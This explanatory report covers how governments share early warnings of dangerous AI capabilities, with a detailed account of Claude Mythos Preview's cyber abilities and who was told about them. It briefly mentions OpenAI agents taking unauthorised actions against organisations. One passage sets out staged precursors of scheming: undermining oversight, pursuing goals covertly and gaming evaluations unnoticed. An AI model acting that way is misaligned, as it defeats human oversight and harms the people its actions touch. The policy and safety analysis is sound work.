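# Sharing early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities between governments

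## What is an early warning of a dangerous AI capability?

An early warning of a dangerous AI capability is a notice that reaches a government before the capability becomes public or widely available. A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided or helping to make a biological weapon, that could cause severe harm if people misused the model or lost control of it. The notice may come from the company that built the model or from officials who tested it. Its value depends on lead time, the period between the warning and when others, including attackers, can use the capability. During that period, the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids can fix weaknesses in their systems.

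Warnings mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Developers test and use these models privately before they sell access, so a dangerous capability can exist for a while inside one company. Outsiders find it hard to judge how much more capable the private models are. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report on worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, and the claim that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

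### Capabilities, tests and testers

There is no agreed threshold for when an AI capability becomes dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from a US executive order of October 2023, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The paper prefers the term "dual-use" because a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for a defender. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for it said such definitions are too vague to use. A company that cannot tell what counts may report everything to avoid liability, and overwhelm the officials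 who must read the reports. It may also report too little if it fears that some reports fall outside the law's protection.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given thing. Testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds. Success is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because extra software tools or further training can bring out a skill that the first test missed. A new capability can therefore go unnoticed for some time. The interviewees also said that a test written for one company's model often does not carry over to another's. For these reasons, a government that has received no warning cannot conclude that no model has a dangerous capability.

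Government bodies generally called AI safety institutes do much of the official testing of advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Most institutes cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, count this as an advantage because companies speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it tests models and can also investigate and order corrections.

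An early warning differs from an incident report, which gives notice that an AI system has already caused or nearly caused harm. Two events behind the minister's speech show the difference. In one, OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions against organisations that included the Australian government, which needed to know what the agents had touched and whether they had got out. In the other, Anthropic had held back the full release of a model it judged too dangerous for the public. That model had no victims yet but a very large number of possible ones, and whoever heard about it had to work out what to protect.

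A software vulnerability report is narrower than an early warning of a dangerous AI capability. It describes one flaw in one product and goes to the maker, whose patch largely resolves the matter. A model that can find such flaws may find thousands, and patching any one product doesn't remove that ability. The two kinds of report sometimes overlap, since a user who tricks a model past its safeguards has found a flaw in the safeguards and may also have found a dangerous capability.

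An early warning is different from pre-release access, which is permission for an outside tester to use a model before the public can. A government with pre-release access can write its own warning, while one that receives only a warning must trust the sender's tests.

### How much a warning can contain

Warnings can be graded into four levels by how much detail they reveal. The examples below extend two hypothetical cases from O'Brien and colleagues, one about attacks on infrastructure and one about a biological design tool.

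| Level | What the recipient learns or gets | Cyber example | Biological example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a danger exists, and in what field | An unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software unaided | A new design tool yields workable virus designs far more often than older tools |
| 2 | What is exposed and how to protect it | The types of controller at risk, the patches to install, the machines to disconnect meanwhile | DNA suppliers' screening would miss some orders; suppliers should check their customers and change how they screen |
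| 3 | Test results and methods | How often the model succeeded, on which tasks, with what tools | The share of designs that worked in a laboratory, and how the testers measured it |
| 4 | The model, or the techniques that draw the capability out | Use of the model itself, or the prompts and software that made it succeed | The tool itself, with the further training that produced the result |

In the cyber case, a ministry with a level 1 warning can put its incident teams on alert, bring forward maintenance and press the developer for more information, but it cannot tell an electricity company what to fix. Mediafax's *Șefa spionilor britanici avertizează asupra unui pericol uriaș* reports a joint statement with roughly this level of detail, issued in late 2026 by three US security bodies, including the National Security Agency. The statement said that the newest models had proved able to get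 round encryption, with real implications for communications infrastructure. Sharing a warning at this level carries a modest risk, because news that something is possible encourages others to try it.

Substantial protection starts at level 2, because operators then know which machines to fix. Until they fix them, the same document is a list of targets, and the slower the repairs, the more harm a leak could do. Repairs can be extensive; Narayan said that one British programme had fixed over a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems. Level 3 mainly helps specialists, who can check whether the developer's alarm is justified and compare models, but the description of methods would also save an attacker or a competitor some work. Level 4 lets defenders use the model to find holes in their own software before anyone else does, but a thief who got the same material would have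 the capability itself.

The same order applies to biology, but the warnings are less useful relative to their risk. A health ministry can do little with a level 1 notice except ask questions. At level 2, few recipients can use the warning, mainly the companies that make DNA to order. They generally screen orders against a database of known pathogens, and the hypothetical tool can design dangerous proteins that look unlike anything in it. Warning them also reveals which check has stopped working, and replacing that check takes research, whereas a software flaw might need only a patch. Laboratory results at level 3 are close to the sensitive part of the work. The tool itself, at level 4, could speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, but only for governments with the laboratories to use it. Each additional recipient therefore adds more risk and less protection than in the cyber case,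 which is a reason to share level 2 cyber warnings widely and biological ones much more sparingly.

O’Brien and colleagues propose a report near the top of this scale. A developer would give its own government a full account of the evaluations and their results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which are trade secrets and attractive to thieves. Intelligence agencies share secret reports at a lower level of detail by using a "tearline", a portion of the report that conveys the substance without the sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix suggest that safety institutes adopt it. An institute could then hold a level 3 report and pass a level 2 extract to governments that lack secure systems. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, makes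 a similar division for information about a developer's own security. The public would learn whether the company meets its commitments, but only its home government would see the precise measures, because they could guide an attacker.

### Finder, coordinator, defender

In software security, people who find a problem tell those who can fix it before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. O'Brien and his co-authors adapted it to AI, with three roles. The finder, who discovers the capability, may be the developer, a contractor such as the testing organisation METR, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder reports to a coordinator, a single office that sorts reports by subject and urgency and passes the serious ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, DNA suppliers and firms that rent out computing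 power. The proposed office would have about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them at first from five to ten companies.

The scheme works only if, while the defenders prepare, malicious actors either do not know that the capability is available or cannot get a system that has it. Theft, a leak, a boastful post or the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it run, which anyone can then copy) would reveal the capability to them, give them access to it, or both.

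In the cyber scenario, a leading company's tests during training show a leap in a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US body that protects such infrastructure. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits its deployment. Federal agencies then work with the company to use the model to find flaws in several sectors' systems and patch them. A year later, a US adversary builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves almost nothing.

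This scenario was written to show a process succeeding, and that success depends on the year it allows. The biological scenario assumes that many other actors could produce a similar tool within six to twelve months, which leaves far less time for slow verification or disagreement between agencies.

They also list four gaps in 2024. First, tests were unreliable, and nobody had agreed which results should cause alarm. Second, reporting was difficult because companies feared leaks and damage to their reputations, employees lacked whistleblower protection, and confirming some capabilities could break the law, for example if a tester made a banned substance to check the model's recipe. Third, no US office had the job of coordination or the resources for it. Fourth, CISA could handle cyber threats and the health department biological ones, but no agency was clearly responsible for defending against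 a model that deceives its overseers or acts on its own.

The design was for one country and relied on that same executive order of 2023, number 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to give test results to the US government. Even while the order was in force, the paper called this legal footing weak, because the order stretched a power that officials had used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and it called for legislation from Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, asked Congress to make the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the clearing house and to require developers to report to it. The idea was still only a proposal in July 2026, when Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*,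 argued for an "AI threat fusion center" after Anthropic had slowed the release of its Mythos model over its cyber capabilities. After the November elections Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thought that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract a supermajority, though it would cover harm that had already happened.

### Warning in stages

Several of the experts interviewed in 2024 worried that a warning system triggered only by a sudden leap could miss small improvements that add up, since no single one may look worth a report. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, address this by breaking a dangerous capability into precursory capabilities, simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to pick locks, which requires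 skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work, which requires steady hands, and before any of that the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. They group these skills into zones that lead to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

One worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the early zones, the system can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Further along, it can reason about the need to undermine oversight, then achieve goals covertly, then do so under strong oversight. At the end, it can game its evaluations without anyone noticing.

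Developers would report each precursor to a safety institute when they first detect it, before release. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model neared the red line, classifying it if necessary. Institutes would also alert one another, provided the receiving institute could keep the information safe. Because the zones measure how close a model is to danger and the four levels measure how much a warning discloses, institutes could share a detailed report on an early precursor more freely than a brief report on a model close to the red line.

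An early warning gives governments more time. The EU's AI Act gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model has "high impact capabilities", which Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes as too late. Company disclosures have come later still. OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May 2024 and published its safety documentation on 8 August. Early warnings depend on a map of the skills that lead to each dangerous capability. *Precursory Capabilities* presents its map for scheming only as an illustration, and rival companies would need to agree on similar maps for cyber and biological capabilities. The paper proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, broker a first version. Many early precursors are also ordinary skills, such as the ability to write good code, which comes before the ability to write an attack. An institute that heard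 about every such step could be flooded with reports, which is also a risk when definitions are vague. A model may also gain these skills in a different order than a human would.

### Why the matter crosses borders

O'Brien's team addressed most of their advice to the US government because most advanced AI developers are in the United States. They named China and Britain as the next countries in need of a reporting system. But the systems at risk are nearly everywhere, since a water company in a country with no AI industry may run the same control software as one in Texas. According to Mediafax, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said at the Doha Forum that a model released anywhere can create risks everywhere.

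The American scenario shows how a national system leaves out other countries. It describes a threat to infrastructure "throughout the US and other nations", but the patching and the good outcome are confined to the United States. The possible government responses it lists include passing information to other governments so that they can prepare. This could happen through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), bilaterally, or through the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The details are left for later research. Pistillo and Stix go further by proposing alerts between institutes, but such an alert needs an institute at the other end, and they could name only ten jurisdictions with one or something like it.

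The companies' own promises have the same limit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen developers promised to share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A developer's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Any other state, even one whose hospitals and power stations are exposed to the danger, receives a warning only if the company decides to trust it or a government that already knows passes the warning on.

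## Which governments were told about Claude Mythos, and what did the warning let them do?

In spring 2026 Anthropic had to decide which governments to tell about a dangerous capability. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. No binding rule required Anthropic to notify any government, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic briefed US officials before it announced the model and let Britain's AISI test it. It held conversations with Germany's cyber agency, and the EU's agency waited until the end of May for an invitation.

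### The leak and the briefing in Washington

News of the model first got out by accident in late March, when security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files from Anthropic's website in an open store. Anthropic's publishing system had made the files public by default. One was a draft blog post about the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's prediction that models would soon exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and, according to Digital Watch, brought its announcement forward to 7 April. For about two weeks, both governments and attackers had only a level 1 warning.

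Some officials learned more because Anthropic briefed senior members of the US government, including CISA and CAISI, before the announcement on what the model could do for attackers and defenders. It also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but the newsletter Platformer could not tell whether anyone had accepted. Platformer's account came from Anthropic, and its writer discloses that his fiancé works at the company. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later publicly confirmed the briefing and said the company would talk to the administration about its next models too.

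Anthropic and the administration were fighting in court at the time. On 27 February the administration had ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. The Defense Department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The briefing went ahead despite the dispute, but the dispute gave officials a reason to hesitate over the offer of help.

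### From 7 April to 2 June

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products, and that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

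The same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of the big Wall Street banks to explain the risks. In London, officials from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. Digital Watch notes that the regulators started these talks themselves. British banks, insurers and exchanges expected briefings within two weeks.

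AISI published its test results on Monday 13 April. If Digital Watch is right that no independent technical authority had the model before the announcement, AISI tested it and wrote up the results within a week.

Around the same time, Politico asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model. BSI had learned something about how the model worked from these talks but had not been able to test it. Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party* took Politico's report to imply that some agencies had seen a limited preview of an unknown kind. Neither article names an agency that had run its own tests.

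ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The European Commission's AI Office had an ongoing dialogue with the company under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic had signed. Politico got no answer on whether that dialogue covered Mythos or whether the office had access to the model.

No EU agency had access to Mythos for almost eight weeks after the announcement. On 1 June Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing and that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare,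 communications and hardware among their sectors. ENISA lost its access under a US directive issued later in June.

The table sorts the recipients by the four levels of detail: (1) that a danger exists, (2) what is exposed and how to protect it, (3) test results and methods, and (4) the model itself.

| Recipient | When | What it received | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who read the announcement | 7 April | The danger, test scores, and details of some flaws that already had patches | 1 and part of 3; 2 only for patched flaws |
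| Project Glasswing's first members | From some weeks before 7 April | Use of the model | 4 |
| CISA and CAISI (US) | Before 7 April | A briefing on attack and defence, and an offer of help with evaluation | At least 1; full content unpublished |
| Heads of large US banks | 7 April | An account of the risks from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve | 1, possibly more |
| AISI (UK) | By 13 April | Use of the model for testing | 4 |
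| BSI (Germany) | By mid-April | Talks on how the model works | Above 1; no access |
| Dutch cyber agency | By mid-April | No technical details of the flaws, by its own account | 1, plus whatever was public |
| EU AI Office | April | A general dialogue that may or may not have covered Mythos | Unknown |
| ENISA (EU) | Invitation at the end of May | A promise of access | 4, promised |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | From 2 June, after security checks | Use of the model | 4 |

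Anthropic published the model's scores against its predecessors, which is level 3 information, but almost nobody could find out which products were at risk, because most of the flaws had no fix yet. A cyber agency in The Hague or Warsaw therefore knew a lot about the model but very little about its own country's exposure.

### Anthropic's reasons and Europe's complaints

In April Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the model. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, including some who might not deploy them safely, so defenders needed a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model. It chose the launch partners because their systems make up a large share of what attackers can reach. For the June extension it chose organisations whose code could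 cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

These are reasons for choosing companies. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and it offered to work with American "local, state, and federal representatives". It said that governments across the world had essential roles to play, but not how they would get the information they needed. Neither announcement explains why Britain had the model in April and Germany did not.

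There is a case for ignoring national borders when the aim is to fix software. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, a hospital in Rotterdam gets the repair in its next update, whether or not anyone has briefed the Dutch government. Telling twenty more governments about an unpatched flaw would not speed up the repair and would create twenty more places from which the details could leak. But software whose makers are outside the project, such as a ministry's own code or a records system used by a few dozen regional hospitals, would get no scan and no patch. This approach also doesn't help organisations that install updates late or run equipment too old to receive them. National agencies exist partly to find and chase such organisations, and they can do it better if they know what to look for. The June extension narrowed the gap by adding suppliers in power, water and healthcare.

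The Europeans who spoke to Politico objected mainly to who was making the decisions. Claudia Plattner, the head of BSI, asked whether tools this powerful would eventually reach the open market, and said the question had profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were choosing how to handle the risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised on the EU's code of practice, wanted rules on disclosure and oversight. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said Europe had no plan for getting access to models like this one. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the legal reason the EU could be sidelined was that Anthropic had not put the model on the market.

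The Decoder blames Europe's own weakness and argues that Anthropic shared the model with the body best able to use it, AISI. By its count, AISI has £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, and it has tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but in autumn 2025 it had vacancies in key leadership posts, rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs. France and Spain have built their own institutes.

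That may well explain who got to test the model, but not who got a briefing. An agency needs skilled staff to attack a simulated network with an unreleased model, and far fewer to read a list of affected product types and call the companies that run them. Nothing in the reporting suggests that ENISA became a stronger testing body between April, when it would not say whether it had any contact with Anthropic, and the end of May, when it got its invitation. It is more likely that Anthropic brought in more participants as it gained confidence in the project.

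### What the recipients did with it

AISI could do the most, and its results show what a tester can learn with access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, capture-the-flag, a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

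The harder kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this failure doesn't show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

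The test networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

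Britain's response is partly public. AISI told organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, and pointed them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. The financial regulators arranged to brief their sector. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote "We've taken action based on our findings", without saying what the action was. In October he mentioned about a thousand weaknesses in government systems, but it is unclear whether they were connected to the Mythos tests.

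The Dutch agency's spokesman, Job Holzhauer, told Politico that the real impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details, Gizmodo reports. AISI's published results would not have solved this, because they measured how well the model attacks a practice network. The Dutch wanted to know which real products contained the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found, how serious the flaws were, and how many of the products ran on Dutch systems. Only Anthropic and the software makers had that information. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch when Anthropic announced the model, according to Digital Watch, so a full list would have been extremely valuable to a thief. For many of the flaws, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing now but will let anyone check later that the company knew those details.

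Anthropic could still have offered governments a count of serious flaws by type of product, with the expected date of the fixes, instead of a full list or nothing. The Dutch agency would then have known whether to prepare its hospitals or its water companies for a burst of urgent updates. An attacker who saw the count would have learned much less than from the flaws themselves.

On current evidence, software makers made the repairs. Anthropic reported three flaws to the software's maintainers and described them publicly only after the maintainers had patched them. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system often used in firewalls. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and the third was a chain of weaknesses in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. By June, the first 50 or so partners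 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

Governments issued advice and held meetings. The Decoder, Gizmodo and Digital Watch covered the official response, and none names a government agency that patched a system because of the warning. Agencies may have done so quietly. The clearest public result of AISI's privileged access was a page of general advice, which the Dutch could read on the same day as the British.

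A single warning also goes out of date quickly. On 13 May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", an industrial simulation, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* confirms that no model had passed the industrial simulation before. An electricity company that had judged its control systems a lower priority after reading the April results now had reason to change its mind, and could learn this because AISI published the update. A government that had received only one private briefing, in April, would have gone on working from the old result.

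### How long the warning stayed useful

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban users. Developers can't do this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines, and nobody can recall the copies. The lead time therefore ends at about the time someone releases an open-weight model as capable as the one in the warning, though theft or a leak can end it sooner.

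AISI measured this gap in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. AISI then looked for the older closed model with the most similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

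Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months for AI in general.

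If Mythos Preview's lead time is 4 to 7 months, counted from the announcement on 7 April, the warning would have lost most of its value between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic told the Commission of ENISA's invitation at the end of May, about 54 days after the announcement. That delay used up 44% of a four-month lead time, or 25% of a seven-month one. With the longer lead times of 2025, it would have used up between 18% and 30%. As lead times shorten, the same delay in briefing governments uses up a larger share of them, and each recipient still has to pass the warning on to the companies that must act.

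The estimated lag could be too short for Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that it had compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, so its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI gives some support to a longer estimate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, but remained far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. The test included 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

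The estimate could also be too long, because other companies' closed models matter too. Digital Watch relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in offensive cyber skills. But in the same month as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen in its testing. Once two companies have a capability, keeping it secret depends on the security of both. The price also falls. A full attempt at a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

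### A warning published to everyone

In December 2026 AISI warned all governments at once of another jump in cyber capabilities by publishing *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), which reports on two OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

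Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to discover in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for offices, administrators and researchers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on each machine. The model started without a password. Its task was to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account on the research network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

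GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with one more cut short by a fault in the testing equipment, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the simulation and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

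The caveats point in opposite directions. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reports, because the models behaved in ways that it had not seen before, designing experiments and building their own tools. More money, better software around the model or a human guide might improve the results further. On the other side, several features made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one:

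- A fault in the router let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they never had to break in from outside.
- No human or AI security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well with the simulation software.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

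The "floor" therefore applies to the models' skill at this kind of task and is little evidence of their chances against a company with a competent security team. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual now, so a real company's network might be easier or harder to attack.

The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside the results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. He wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the test was not evidence that a model could evade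 a capable security team. He told organisations to patch flaws within hours, take systems off the internet if they did not need to be there, and treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

Dutch or Kenyan agencies could read all of this on the same day as British companies, which was not true of Anthropic's briefings in April. British officials still had a small head start, because the NCSC had its advice ready when the results came out. The report could be published because it contained results and general advice, but no list of unpatched flaws in real products. Haigh also put a limit on the time available, expecting open-weight models to reach comparable cyber skills during 2027. He cited AISI's estimate that they were four to six months behind.

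## Which governments should a developer warn?

Anthropic decided for itself which governments to brief about Mythos. If developers and governments agreed on a rule in advance, each cyber agency would know whether to expect a warning, and outsiders could judge whether a developer had followed the rule. At least five rules are plausible. A developer could warn only its home government, the governments that have a testing agreement with it, every country where it does business, every affected state, or a single hub that passes the warning on.

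### What developers have promised

The closest thing to a shared rule is Commitment VII of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the Seoul summit in May 2024, in which companies promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors". The commitment names only the home government and lets the company choose any others. The company need only share "as appropriate", so it has some say over whether to tell even its home government. The wording allows a developer to warn forty governments or only its own.

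The commitment also covers dangerous capabilities only indirectly, through a separate promise to assess a model's risks before and during training. Belfield reads the two promises together and lists what a company could share before training starts, including the expected dates, the computing power, the capability level the company expects and whether the model will come near a risk threshold. A model's size and training time give a rough idea of what it will be able to do, so a government could compare these figures and ask questions if the company's forecast looked too modest for the computing power.

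A forecast of this kind would be the earliest warning possible, since the model would not exist yet. It would also be the least reliable, because training sometimes produces surprises. Belfield expects companies to resist publishing dates and computing power, because competitors could learn about their costs and release plans. He still sees large benefits in making much of this public. If companies did so, every government would get the forecast at once. The remaining details would go to trusted actors, and his example is again the home government.

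Older promises name specific governments. In 2023 three leading labs pledged to give the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, doubted that access alone would give officials enough foresight. Several developers also promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Other governments, such as Poland's or Kenya's, could not rely on either promise.

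### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to warn only the home government. This limits how many people know about the capability, and the home government is usually best able to act on the warning because it has legal power over the developer and its security services can help protect the model from theft. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient must be able to keep sensitive information secure, understand it, act on it with adequate resources and legal authority, and do so impartially. Their examples of suitable bodies are American and British. But under this rule, the home government decides whether other countries are warned. Officials may see the capability as an advantage over those countries, or may not think of hospitals abroad. When the potential victims are foreigners, impartiality is the quality a home government is most likely to lack.

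A developer could also warn every government that has a testing agreement with it. These governments employ people who can read an evaluation, compare it with their own and judge whether the warning is justified. The list is short, and the developer already knows whom to call. But a testing agreement doesn't automatically include warnings. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted labs to send the British government a report on each major training run. They argued that access to the finished model could not replace these reports, because the company runs some tests that the government can't, using a model doesn't reveal everything about it, and a report can arrive before training is complete. They suggested one report at least a month before training and another at least a month before release.

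The main weakness of relying on testing agreements is that countries get them for having a capable institute or good relations with the developer, and neither has much to do with how exposed their hospitals are. The developer's home government can also interfere. Business Standard reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI before US officials had reviewed them. A country that relied on its testing agreement for warnings could lose its testing access and its warnings at the same time.

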